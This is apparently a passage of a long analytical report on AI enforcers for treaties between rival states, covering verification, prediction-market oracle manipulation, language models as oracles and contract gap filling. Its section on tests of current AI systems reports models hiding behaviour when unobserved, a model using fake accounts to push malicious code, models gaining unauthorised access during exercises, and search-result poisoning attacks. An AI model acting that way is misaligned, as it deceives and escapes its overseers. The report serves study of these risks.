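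AI is supposed to be the missing enforcer because it could come with strong guarantees that it will follow specified rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer. The AIs would have to be able to construct the deal, and people would have to trust them, but people would not need to understand how the AIs did it.

### How much trust would be enough?

The essay itself raises the main technical objections. Inspecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, does not show how it will behave. One side might subtly sabotage a system that both had trained. The inspectors' tools also need verification, and so do the tools used to verify them.

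*Freeing Thucydides* replies that an agreement needs enough verification, which may be far from perfect. Advanced AIs could train the enforcer together, inspect each other's weights and keep weights in joint custody. Large-scale concealment is hard, and people have made laws and treaties work without being able to inspect each other's minds. The paper guesses that sufficiently powerful AIs could construct such deals, but isn't confident.

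The amount of verification a state needs depends on what the enforcer controls. Using the points from the air-defence example, suppose a state gets 3 with an honest enforcer and 1 without an agreement, when both sides drop the rule. An enforcer that holds only a bond of 2.5 can do limited harm. If the rival has sabotaged it, the state might get 0 for keeping the rule while the rival drops it, and also lose its bond. If the chance of sabotage is *q*, joining is worth 3(1 − *q*) − 2.5*q*. This is better than having no agreement as long as *q* is below about 36 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for an armed enforcer, assuming the state loses 50 points if the enforcer is sabotaged.

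| What the enforcer controls | Result if the rival has sabotaged it | Result without an agreement | Joining pays if the chance of sabotage is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | −2.5 | 1 | 36% |
| Weapons | −50 | 1 | 4% |
| Weapons | −50 | −20 (war) | 43% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the essay's reply depends on how bad the alternative is. Unless it is terrible, an armed enforcer has to pass a much stricter test than one that holds deposits. A government that expects a ruinous war could reasonably hand its weapons to a system even if it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the system works for the enemy. So states might accept an enforcer without solving the verification problem.

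The proposed safeguards also protect against different threats. Joint custody of the weights would make it harder for one side to alter the enforcer later, but would not protect against a flaw someone had introduced during training.

### Leaders who sign, and leaders who attack first

*Freeing Thucydides* does not expect leaders' distrust of AI to be a great obstacle. It expects armies and economies to become increasingly automated, so leaders will already depend on AI systems by the time such a deal is possible. Those systems would negotiate the deal and explain why it was better than the alternatives. But leaders who trust their AI advisers may not trust a joint enforcer, because they can replace an adviser, while the enforcer is useful only if they cannot replace it.

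The author concedes that leaders might also bargain for themselves, so that the AIs serve them instead of the countries they govern, but offers no remedy. The leaders of the most powerful governments could then take everything from everyone else and make the arrangement permanent. The settlement would serve whoever held power when it was made, even if they had bad goals. This makes leaders more likely to sign, but the rest of the population less likely to benefit.

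A reader of the essay objected that the rivals might never negotiate. As the stakes rise, each side's fear of losing may become intolerable, and the rivalry "ends in fire". *AI Takeoff and Nuclear War* describes how this could happen between rational states. If one state is about to build a superweapon, the other might attack now rather than give something up in return for a promise it cannot rely on.

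The essay accepts that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but argues that higher stakes also increase the pressure to negotiate. If one actor were approaching a decisive advantage, the others would try to negotiate or make threats while they still could. The enforcer might not have to be superhuman, since a very large number of trustworthy human-level AIs might be enough. It also acknowledges that constructing the deal, verifying it and building trust could all be slow, and that one actor might win in the meantime.

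This does not answer the reader's objection. Pressure to negotiate does not make an enforcer any quicker to train and inspect, and it could push a frightened government towards attacking. The essay gives no reason to expect that rivals will have the means to reach an agreement before one of them has the means to win.

The rivals would get some practice by starting with small agreements, which the essay predicts will grow into larger ones. But Leskelä points out that a party planning to cheat when the stakes are high would still keep its promises when the stakes are low. Its good record would therefore be weak evidence of what it would do later, especially if winning could remove its rivals altogether.

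### What tests of current AI systems imply

No state has built a joint enforcer, so the closest evidence comes from attempts to show that existing models can be trusted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued in August that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it did not know about. Misalignment here means goals or tendencies that conflict with the developers' intentions. The report acknowledged that it could be wrong if the models had stronger hidden capabilities than the company believed, recognised tests more often than it believed, or misbehaved only in contexts that were hard to find. The last failure would be especially dangerous in an enforcer, which might treat both states fairly for years and then favour one in a crisis over a particular island.

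Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A joint enforcer could not rely on limited capabilities for its safety, because an arbitrator would need to be more capable than the parties and an armed enforcer would need the means to defeat them.

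METR's access was also narrower than a treaty inspector would want. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions. Rivals could not rely on an inspection if one of them could block the findings.

More access would not solve everything, because methods for testing AI systems are immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled ways to measure whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. Companies publish test results, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on the tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute to pressure a real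 developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models were aware of being tested.

An AI can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. States would presumably run many drills with an armed enforcer, and a similar error could turn one into an attack. The incidents were also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the set that contained the fourth case. A later search of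 roughly 481 million found no others as serious.

Research on detecting hidden behaviour is more encouraging. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five small models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Under that condition, for example, one model stopped warning users about obvious dangers. The researchers tried ten ways of provoking the models into revealing these habits, and none distinguished them from five models without hidden habits.

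They then trained all ten models on open examples of the bad behaviour, letting only a small share of the parameters change. The models that already had the hidden habit learned the behaviour faster and more strongly. When too few parameters could change, no model learned anything, and when all the parameters could change, every model learned the behaviour and the difference disappeared. The method also worked on seven models that other researchers had trained not to confess their hidden behaviour.

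Inspectors could use this method without knowing what triggers the behaviour, but they would have to guess what kind of behaviour to look for. For a joint enforcer, the obvious guess is favouritism. Inspectors could train one copy of the enforcer on examples of excusing State A's breaches and another on examples of excusing State B's. If the enforcer learned one bias much more easily than the other, the inspectors would have reason to suspect sabotage. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit, and the largest model they tested had 35 billion parameters. A saboteur who expected this test could try to train the enforcer to pass it.

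Researchers can sometimes remove a hidden goal as well as detect it. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave each of two open models three secret objectives, such as promoting a fictional brand of dessert. They found internal features associated with each objective, and suppressing those features completely stopped the planted behaviour, which had previously appeared throughout the tests. But the researchers had planted the objectives themselves and knew which prompts would bring them out. Inspectors looking for the work of a foreign intelligence service would not have that advantage.

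If inspectors cannot tell what an armed AI enforcer intends, the states have a commitment problem with the enforcer. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that bargains between people and AI systems with broadly human capabilities are especially likely to fail, partly because such systems are hard to interpret and partly because of commitment problems. On present evidence, a joint AI that checks records or holds deposits is easier to justify as an experiment than one that controls weapons.

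### Threats, and who commits first

A state that can bind itself to a treaty can also bind itself to an ultimatum. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, warns that several parties with this ability could lock in incompatible demands.

Leskelä thinks threats may be harder to make credible than offers of cooperation. A party that receives a good offer has a reason to go through a demanding process to check that it is sincere, while the target of a threat would rather not hear the details. Similarly, a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. Simple automatic devices are an exception because they can make a destructive threat credible without the target's help. A joint arbitrator could refuse to certify threats, and Leskelä suggests giving it some minimal rules against aggression.

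Neyman would have the night watchman prevent extortion during negotiations between countries. One reader replied that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because they use leverage over the other side. The European Union used leverage to uphold a trade rule in 2003, when its threat of tariffs helped end the American steel tariffs. An enforcer that banned every threat would ban the main way states now enforce their agreements.

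The order in which parties commit also matters. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni imagines two AI agents, Alice and Bob, in a dispute over a resource. Each commits to a program that will bargain on its behalf, and *T* is the first moment when each knows the other's program. After *T*, the programs exchange demands and announce what they will do if bargaining fails. If Alice has locked in a demand for 50 per cent and Bob one for 70 per cent, the demands are incompatible, and each carries out its fallback, which may be to fight.

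Before *T*, an agent can commit to limits on its program, prepare, or open and close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments. Committing early to a high demand can force the other side to give way, but only if the other side finds out in time. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program that she cannot yet make credible. She might close her channel until the program is credible, so that Bob gains nothing by committing first. Bob might do the same, and they could then unknowingly commit to incompatible demands.

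Conditional commitments can reduce this danger. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise accept any share of at least half. But her program would still fight if Bob's insisted on 70 per cent, because that would leave her with less than half. The agents could instead add a provision that reopens negotiations when their first demands are incompatible.

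To simplify, DiGiovanni assumes that there are only two agents, that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium, so the model does not guarantee that they will avoid a clash.

DiGiovanni gives the rulebook of a jointly trained AI as one example of what such agents might bargain over. Two states planning an enforcer would face this problem while still writing its rules. Each would have a reason to commit to its demands before the enforcer existed, when no joint system could yet refuse to certify a threat.

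## How does an automatic enforcer find out that a term was broken?

A smart contract cannot check whether an officer was in charge of an air-defence battery on a given day, so Lehmann concluded that a smart treaty needs a trusted third party. Engineers call the source of such facts an oracle, and the difficulty of finding a trustworthy one the oracle problem. The code pays out as soon as it receives a report of a breach, so whoever controls the report can decide whether the penalty is paid.

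### How accurate the reports need to be

The 2.5-point bond that protected the air-defence rule was calculated for a perfect enforcer. Now suppose the enforcer detects a breach with probability *d* and raises a false alarm against a compliant state with probability *f*. A forfeited bond *B* goes to a neutral fund.

If its rival keeps the rule, a state that also keeps it can expect 3 − *fB* points, because false alarms sometimes make it lose its bond. A state that drops the rule can expect 5 − *dB*. Complying is therefore at least as good when (*d* − *f*)*B* is 2 or more, so weaker detection requires a bigger bond. Without an agreement, both states drop the rule and get 1 point each, so signing makes sense only if 3 − *fB* is at least 1. This means that *fB* can be at most 2, so false alarms limit how big the bond can be.

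| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Smallest bond that deters | Largest bond a state would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2 | No limit |
| 90% | 10% | 2.5 | 20 |
| 67% | 33% | 6 | 6 |
| 60% | 40% | 10 | 5 |

At the accuracy in the last row, any bond large enough to deter cheating would be too large for anyone to risk.

In general, let *g* be what a state gains by cheating and *s* what it gains from a working agreement compared with none. The bond has to lie between *g*/(*d* − *f*) and *s*/*f*, which is possible only if *d*/*f* is at least 1 + *g*/*s*. In the air-defence example, *g* and *s* are both 2, so the enforcer must be at least twice as likely to penalise a breach as to penalise compliance. An enforcer that is equally good at recognising both needs to be right only two times in three. The required accuracy rises with the gain from cheating. If a crisis made a faster air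 defence worth 9 points instead of 5, the same enforcer would have to be right four times in five.

Frequent checking makes a false alarm more likely over time. An enforcer that checks a state every day, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each time, has about a 31 per cent chance of wrongly penalising that state at least once within a year.

If the forfeited bond went to the rival instead of a neutral fund, the two states' losses from honest mistakes would cancel out on average, but each state would profit from framing the other. Large bonds also invite bribery. A state that has broken the rule would pay up to *B* to keep the report from being sent, so the largest worthwhile bribe is eight times as large with a bond of 20 as with a bond of 2.5. A bond near the bottom of the workable range is therefore safer.

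The detection rate also depends on how a state cheats. A state planning a breach will look for the kind that the enforcer is worst at detecting, so the enforcer's accuracy on ordinary cases tends to overstate its accuracy on planned breaches.

### Sensors, appointed reporters and markets

The obvious oracle for a simple physical fact is an instrument. Lehmann warns that a faulty instrument could trigger a payment by accident. Somebody could also tamper with the instrument or change the conditions it measures.

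*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found evidence that bettors manipulated the price used to settle bets on Polymarket, a platform where people use cryptocurrency to bet on events. In February 2026 Polymarket introduced bets on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise over the next five minutes. A data feed that combined prices from major exchanges settled them automatically. Some bettors apparently bought or sold enough Bitcoin in the last ten seconds to change the result. A side with at least a 90 per cent chance of winning just before the close normally lost 1 per cent of the time, but it lost 34 per cent of the time when a large late push went against it. Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators, based on their profits rather than direct evidence of intent. Those accounts made $8.2 million in the affected rounds over two months.

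This could work even when the feed was accurate. The manipulators only had to pay for a few seconds of distorted trading, and the bets they won were worth more. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling on the average price over the final minute, so a ten-second push counted for only a sixth as much. Accounts that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Treaty designers could copy this by recording who is at the controls throughout a watch, instead of at moments the state can predict. But the instruments would be on the territory of the state they monitor, and that state would have far more to gain from manipulation than a Bitcoin bettor.

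The two states could instead appoint people to report breaches. Kalshi, a prediction market under US federal regulation, has its own staff settle bets from official sources and refers unclear cases to a committee. People can handle almost any question this way, but a state could corrupt them by bribing, threatening or infiltrating a small group, and no deposit makes that expensive. Kalshi's staff have a licence and a business to protect, while a treaty inspectorate would have mainly its reputation. Requiring several reporters to agree before the contract pays out would cut false alarms, but if they had to be unanimous, a state could hide a breach by corrupting just one.

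Prediction markets still need a reporter. If traders bet on whether State A has invaded State B, someone has to decide who won. Lehmann considers an alternative, the self-resolving market, in which the code uses the market price to settle the bet. The contracts in such a market are worth only what other traders will pay for them, and Lehmann compares the market to a bubble. A state about to lose a deposit worth billions could afford to trade heavily for an afternoon to push the price in its favor.

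### Staked voting

Polymarket settles many of the bets that are harder to settle mechanically through UMA, a system that pays strangers to establish facts. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. Other people have between two hours and two days to challenge it by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer stands. If the dispute continues, holders of the UMA token vote in proportion to the tokens they have staked, and an answer needs 65 per cent to win. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake, so each voter tries to guess what the others will say, and the truth is usually the most obvious guess. Kleros, a similar service for arbitration, draws small juries at random from people who have staked tokens, and a losing party can pay to appeal to a larger jury.

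Most proposed answers go undisputed. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 159,447 proposed answers on Polymarket and 1,604 disputes, or about one in a hundred. Many disputes only correct an answer that was proposed too early. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, classified 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54 per cent ended in that ruling.

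A challenge period works for a football score because anyone can look up the score and dispute a false report. An unchallenged report of "no breach" would prove little if the breach depended on who gave an order inside a command post, because outsiders can't check that.

Liu and colleagues also calculate when attacking the vote is profitable. To deter an attack, the stake behind the vote, multiplied by the share needed to win, must be at least as large as the gain from a false result. If voters stake $100 million and 65 per cent decides the outcome, the vote can protect up to $65 million. The researchers applied this rule to 3,029 challenged Polymarket bets, using the money still wagered on each one as the possible gain. For 24 of them, the possible gain exceeded the cost of controlling UMA's vote.

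That is fewer than one in a hundred, but a serious treaty would be among them. Protecting a deposit as large as Libya's $4.6 billion would take about $7.1 billion in stake, but all UMA tokens were worth about $95 million in July 2025, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*.

Even the $65 million figure assumes that attackers lose their stake. In UMA the winning vote defines the correct answer, so a successful attacker keeps the stake and loses money only if the scandal lowers the token's price. An attacker also might not have to buy many tokens. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how decentralised prediction markets work, reports that five accounts held 45.6 per cent of UMA's votes and that the top 13 held more than 65 per cent.

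A vote can settle a bet incorrectly, as happened on Polymarket in March 2025. Traders had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. There was no agreement, but someone proposed "Yes" as the outcome and the vote upheld it. The market's estimate of the chance of a deal jumped from 9 to 100 per cent between 24 and 25 March, according to CoinMarketCap's *Polymarket Faces Backlash as $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Bet Resolves Incorrectly*. Users accused one large holder of casting 5 million tokens, a quarter of the total vote, from three accounts. Polymarket conceded that the result had gone against its users' expectations but did not refund them, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

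A quarter of the vote is well short of 65 per cent, so other voters must have voted the same way. *SoK* suggests that people may be afraid to vote for the truth once a large holder visibly backs something else, because they expect to end up on the losing side. A secret ballot helps reduce this fear. UMA's voters submit sealed votes and reveal them later, but a large holder can still announce its choice. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reports on a lawsuit that accuses Polymarket of using a process open to manipulation.

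Liu and colleagues propose a second level of review, in which anyone who thought a vote was wrong could post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. The original payout would stand, but the reviewer could confiscate the stake of those who voted for the false answer and use it to compensate the victims. Voters would also receive a reward for checking the evidence. In simulations, $480 was enough for 99 per cent of the bets that the available stake could secure, even when checking cost each voter $4 on average.

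The security proof assumes that someone appeals every manipulated vote and that the reviewer always rules correctly. The two states would therefore still need a third party they both trust, although it would have less to do. Voters must also be able to find the truth in public evidence, and $4 would not pay for an inspection of an air-defence base. The same stake also could not safely secure many treaties in a general crisis, because attackers who corrupt two votes at once can lose the stake only once.

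### When the facts need judgment

In the minerals case, the vote got a plain fact wrong. Polymarket's most famous dispute was about what counted as a suit. Bettors had wagered on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear one between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers. Some bettors called this a suit, and others pointed out that he wore no tie and that the pieces did not match.

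UMA's voters considered the question three times. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* shows that "Yes" never got more than about 7 per cent, and the bet closed as "No" on 8 July after $242 million in trading. This was consistent with the voters' ruling in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket caught in crossfire over Zelenskyy suit bet*. Angry traders alleged manipulation, which UMA's co-founder denied. Neither side could prove its case because there was no agreed definition of a suit.

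Requiring voters to stake more would not have settled this. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it makes no sense to punish voters for a wrong answer when there is no single right one. Their design can protect a vote on a plain fact from bribery, but the parties need to agree on who decides matters of judgment.

Similar disputes continued in 2026. In June a $345 million bet on a peace deal with Iran stalled because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). Another bet depended on whether a company called Strategy had sold Bitcoin in time, because it sold before the deadline but disclosed the sale afterwards. Naming a data source in advance does not always prevent disputes. In December bettors were disputing whether there had been activity in the digital wallets of Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified inventor.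 The rules count any wallet that the analytics firm Arkham attributes to Nakamoto, but users still challenged two proposals to settle the bet as "Yes" (EconoTimes, *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*).

Polymarket often clarifies its rules while a bet is running. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications from the creators of bets. Most of those that could be matched to a request for an answer came before anyone had proposed an answer. That is better than clarifying after a dispute, but people had already bet under the old wording. Anyone allowed to clarify a treaty would likewise share control of the penalty.

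Better drafting would prevent some disputes, though perhaps not most. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave language models the rules of 1,098 bets, half of which had ended in a dispute, and asked whether each bet had been disputed. The best model was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Wen and colleagues infer that disputes come mainly from messy events and conflicting reports rather than from the wording. Newer models might find more clues in the text.

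The air-defence rule raises a question of fact, whether an officer's key signed a launch order, and a question of judgment, whether the officer was "in charge". The accuracy condition is hard to apply to the judgment because *d* and *f* assume there is a right answer. Each state would have to forecast how the adjudicator will rule, and it would probably count any ruling it disagreed with as a false alarm. The states could replace the judgment with a measurement, such as whether the officer had at least 60 seconds to review each launch. A sensor could check that, but a state could then comply even if the officer paid no attention.

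### Language models as oracles

Traditional oracles pass on data such as prices without interpreting it. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) describes how a language model could read news reports or official documents and judge whether they establish a fact. It would then be able to answer some questions that sensors cannot, at much lower cost than a human jury.

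*Connecting Large Language Models with Blockchain* (2024) describes how a contract could send out a question and name the language model that should answer it. Several computers would obtain answers, agree on a common result and send it back to the contract. On GenLayer, a blockchain designed for this purpose, participating computers run language models and accept a result when enough of them agree.

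*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that in early tests GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly settled 89.3 per cent of a set of Polymarket questions. UMA's own bot settled 75 per cent correctly, partly because people had submitted many of the answers before the deadline. Answers that people proposed to UMA were right 98.2 per cent of the time. On sports questions, both AI systems were right more than 99 per cent of the time.

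Disputed cases are a harder test. Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 disputed bets and let them search only for information from before UMA's decision. The best model agreed with UMA 89.6 per cent of the time and the worst 71.4 per cent. But the score measures agreement with UMA's voters, so a model that endorsed a corrupt ruling would be marked correct.

Using several models instead of one improves accuracy only slightly. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three models from different developers on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, giving them the same search results. Each model was right about 82 per cent of the time. A majority vote was right 82.9 per cent of the time, or 83.4 per cent when more confident models counted for more. If the models had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been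 right about 91 per cent of the time.

The models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77 per cent of the time. One question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The models found evidence of cuts of about that size, but all three answered "No" because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. In other cases they took a gap in the search results as proof that something had not happened. A monitor that did this would clear any state that kept its breach out of the records.

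When the models debated, reading each other's reasoning with the option to change their answers, accuracy fell to about 76 per cent. Kota attributes this to confident models persuading others to abandon correct answers. But few answers changed in the debate, and those changes corrected nearly as many mistakes as they introduced, so persuasion can't explain most of the drop.

When the models disagreed, the majority was right only 58 per cent of the time. When they were unanimous and highly confident, which happened on 47 per cent of the questions, they were right 97.9 per cent of the time. Kota recommends settling those cases automatically and sending the rest to people.

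Even the full panel would have met the accuracy condition. If it recognised breaches and compliance equally well, its accuracy of 83.4 per cent would support any air-defence bond from about 3 to 12 points. Kota's models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones would do better. A bigger concern is that any model might become less accurate when a government is trying to fool it.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, planted false material in the search results of 13 models to get them to recommend particular products or services. The attacks never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked 31.4 per cent of the time on Gemini 3 Flash. Repeating one false source did not make the attacks more successful, but adding several sources that looked independent raised the success rate on Gemini 3 Flash to 73 per cent.

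Suppose a treaty enforcer has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, but is as easy to fool as Gemini 3 Flash was on average. If a guilty state can hide its breach 31.4 per cent of the time, detection falls to about 62 per cent. If a rival can invent a breach equally often, false alarms rise to about 38 per cent, and no bond works with both rates at those levels.

A suspicious model can also reject legitimate material. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a legitimate piece of software, in 8 of 10 cases where nobody had planted anything. A treaty monitor that rejected honest evidence this often might throw out a complying state's defence.

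Web pages are cheap to make, so an attacker would risk very little compared with someone who tries to buy a vote. If the treaty names a model that anyone can use, a state could also test thousands of false documents on it in private and submit the ones that work, which it could not do with a human jury.

The states could restrict the models to trusted databases, but an attacker could then corrupt the databases. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) tested nine models whose answers drew on a database that the researchers had corrupted. When asked directly about the corrupted entries, the models accepted the false information in all 539 valid trials. When asked open-ended questions, they accepted it in 3 to 55 per cent of trials. Letting the models check claims against primary sources cut the rate for direct questions to 0 to 25 per cent. For the air-defence rule, however, the primary sources would be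 logs kept by the accused state, unless the treaty gives someone else access to the base.

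## Can AI work out what an agreement requires where its text is silent?

Suppose accurate logs from an air-defence base show that software picked a target and an officer approved it four seconds later. An adjudicator still has to decide whether the treaty allows this, and the text may not mention such software. Economists call an agreement that doesn't cover every situation an incomplete contract, and supplying a missing term is called gap filling. In a 2026 experiment, language models were much better than lawyers at predicting terms that researchers had removed from real contracts. But a treaty between rivals will often omit points its negotiators never settled, so there is no original term to predict.

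### Why agreements have gaps

*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) describes three reasons for silence in commercial contracts. The parties may not have thought of the situation, just as few shippers foresaw a container ship blocking the Suez Canal. They may share an understanding but decide that writing it down would cost more than it is worth. Or they may know that they disagree and leave the point vague so that they can sign. An outsider often cannot tell which reason applies.

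Economists add that agreements may be silent about conduct that the parties can observe but no court can verify. For example, two air forces might both know that an officer was making only a token effort, but be unable to prove it. A term requiring "careful attention" would then be hard to enforce, so the drafters might leave it out.

### Who decides in a gap

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart defined ownership as the power to decide how an asset, such as a machine, is used in situations a contract does not cover. They called this power residual control, and Hart and John Moore developed the theory in 1990. Residual control matters even if the parties always reach a sensible result by bargaining, because the party that holds it gets a better deal, and both sides consider this when deciding what to invest in.

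Suppose the air-defence treaty does not cover software that recommends targets, and that using it would be worth 2 points to State A but reduce State B's security by 3 points. If the treaty's silence leaves the choice to A, both states gain if B pays A between 2 and 3 points not to use the software. If silence means that A needs B's consent, A would offer at most 2 points and B would refuse. A goes without the software in both cases, provided the states can enforce their new bargain, but A is at least 2 points better off in the first. The first interpretation would also give A a reason to develop threatening software just to be paid for not using it.

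An AI that fills gaps in a treaty therefore has residual control, and so does anyone who can influence its answers.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged this theory in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999). Parties who cannot describe a future technology may still be able to foresee what it might be worth to each of them. They could then write the contract in terms of those values, for example by banning the use of any technology that harms the other side more than it benefits its owner. When a new technology appears, they report its value to each of them under a procedure that makes lying unprofitable, perhaps by letting each side challenge the other's report and fining whoever is wrong. Maskin and Tirole proved that, under certain conditions, this works as well as describing the technology in advance.

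Hart and Moore replied that such schemes can fail if the parties are free to renegotiate, because they may prefer to cancel a fine once it is due. An automatic enforcer might help, since it could collect the fine anyway. But the procedure also requires each state to know what the technology is worth to the other, and rivals try hard to hide this.

### Rules, standards and code

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle what is allowed before anyone acts, from standards, which leave much of that to whoever judges the case. "The officer must have 60 seconds to review each launch" is a rule, and "an officer must be in charge" is a standard. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) explains that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply. Some apparent gaps in an agreement are standards whose details the parties have left to a court.

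Rules are easier to code than standards because a program has to use inputs it can read to calculate whether a breach occurred. This tempts anyone who wants automatic enforcement to replace a standard with a number. But the 60-second rule would clear officers who pay no attention and penalise one who correctly shot down a missile after 55 seconds.

Language models make standards much easier to apply, so states could automate enforcement without turning every term into a number. They would then rely on a model's judgment about what the treaty requires.

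### An experiment with hidden terms

Researchers had struggled to test that judgment because they had no known correct answers to compare it with. Arbel and Hoffman obtained them by taking signed contracts and hiding a term the parties had negotiated. They described a dispute that the hidden term would have settled and asked readers to choose the right outcome from four options, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

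The main experiment used three contracts from American court filings, which sit behind a paywall, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. Each came with an invented dispute:

- A rapper's booking agency wanted its commission after an injury forced the rapper to cancel a show. The hidden term gave the agency its commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation.
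- An injured worker accepted a $60,000 settlement without telling the law firm handling the claim. The hidden term entitled the firm to its full percentage fee.
- A tea company forecast that it would need 110,000 extra bottles and then refused to take them. The hidden term let the manufacturer charge for stock it had made because of a forecast.

The readers included 465 members of the public, 77 law students, and 48 lawyers and judges. Members of the public were right 55 per cent of the time and the lawyers and judges 59 per cent, with the students in between. Six models, each run 20 times, were right 88 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes, while GLM 5.1, the weakest, scored 70 per cent. The bottle contract was hardest for the models, which did no better on it than the public. The lawyers did worse on it than the public, mostly because they assumed that only a signed purchase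 order could oblige the tea company to pay, which is a common arrangement but not the one these parties had agreed on.

A follow-up question asked about the details of the hidden term, such as how much the tea company owed. About 26 per cent of people and 54 per cent of model runs answered both questions correctly. Guessing would get both right about 6 per cent of the time. In the bottle dispute, 84 model runs correctly found that the company had to pay, but none chose the right price, and nearly all chose the price listed elsewhere in the contract. An enforcer that made this kind of mistake would penalise the correct party but get the amount wrong.

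Other clauses sometimes nearly revealed the answer. Another clause in the booking agreement, for instance, provided that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that the rest of a contract may contain more clues to a term the parties wrote than to one they never wrote.

### What the models relied on

To find out how much the models had learned from the contracts themselves, Arbel and Hoffman reran the test with only each contract's title, and then with versions rewritten to favour the other side. They also tested the models on 119 other commercial contracts, nearly all from 2025 and 2026.

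| Test | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three original contracts | 88% |
| The same contracts, title only | 68% |
| The same contracts, rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |
| 119 other contracts | 87% |
| Terms in those 119 that followed the usual practice | 94% |
| Terms in those 119 that departed from it | 60% |

The models did as well on the fee agreement and the bottle contract without reading them as they did after reading them. Without the text, accuracy fell to just above chance only on the booking agreement. When the researchers rewrote the contracts, the models' answers stayed too close to the usual terms. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the wording of each contract.

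Another test, meant to check whether the models were just good at multiple-choice tests, used 145 newly filed contracts and a yes-or-no question about who should win each dispute. On disputes that other models usually got wrong without the contract, reading it raised accuracy from 26 to 49 per cent, which is still no better than tossing a coin. When the models had to write the missing term, seeing the contract raised their success rate from 53 to 61 per cent, with another model marking the answers.

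The models are unlikely to have repeated answers from their training data. Two of the six had finished training before 112 of the 119 contracts were filed, and they were just as accurate on those. Accuracy was 98 per cent on promissory notes, which follow a standard form, but 61 per cent on clauses about who covers whose losses, which parties tend to negotiate individually.

The overall figure of 87 per cent is high partly because most of the hidden terms were ordinary. Judging from the accuracy rates, fewer than one in five were unusual, though this is approximate because a model classified the terms. Arbel and Hoffman point out that 60 per cent on unusual terms still beats every group of people they tested. But those people saw only the three original contracts, so nobody knows how lawyers would have done on the unusual terms.

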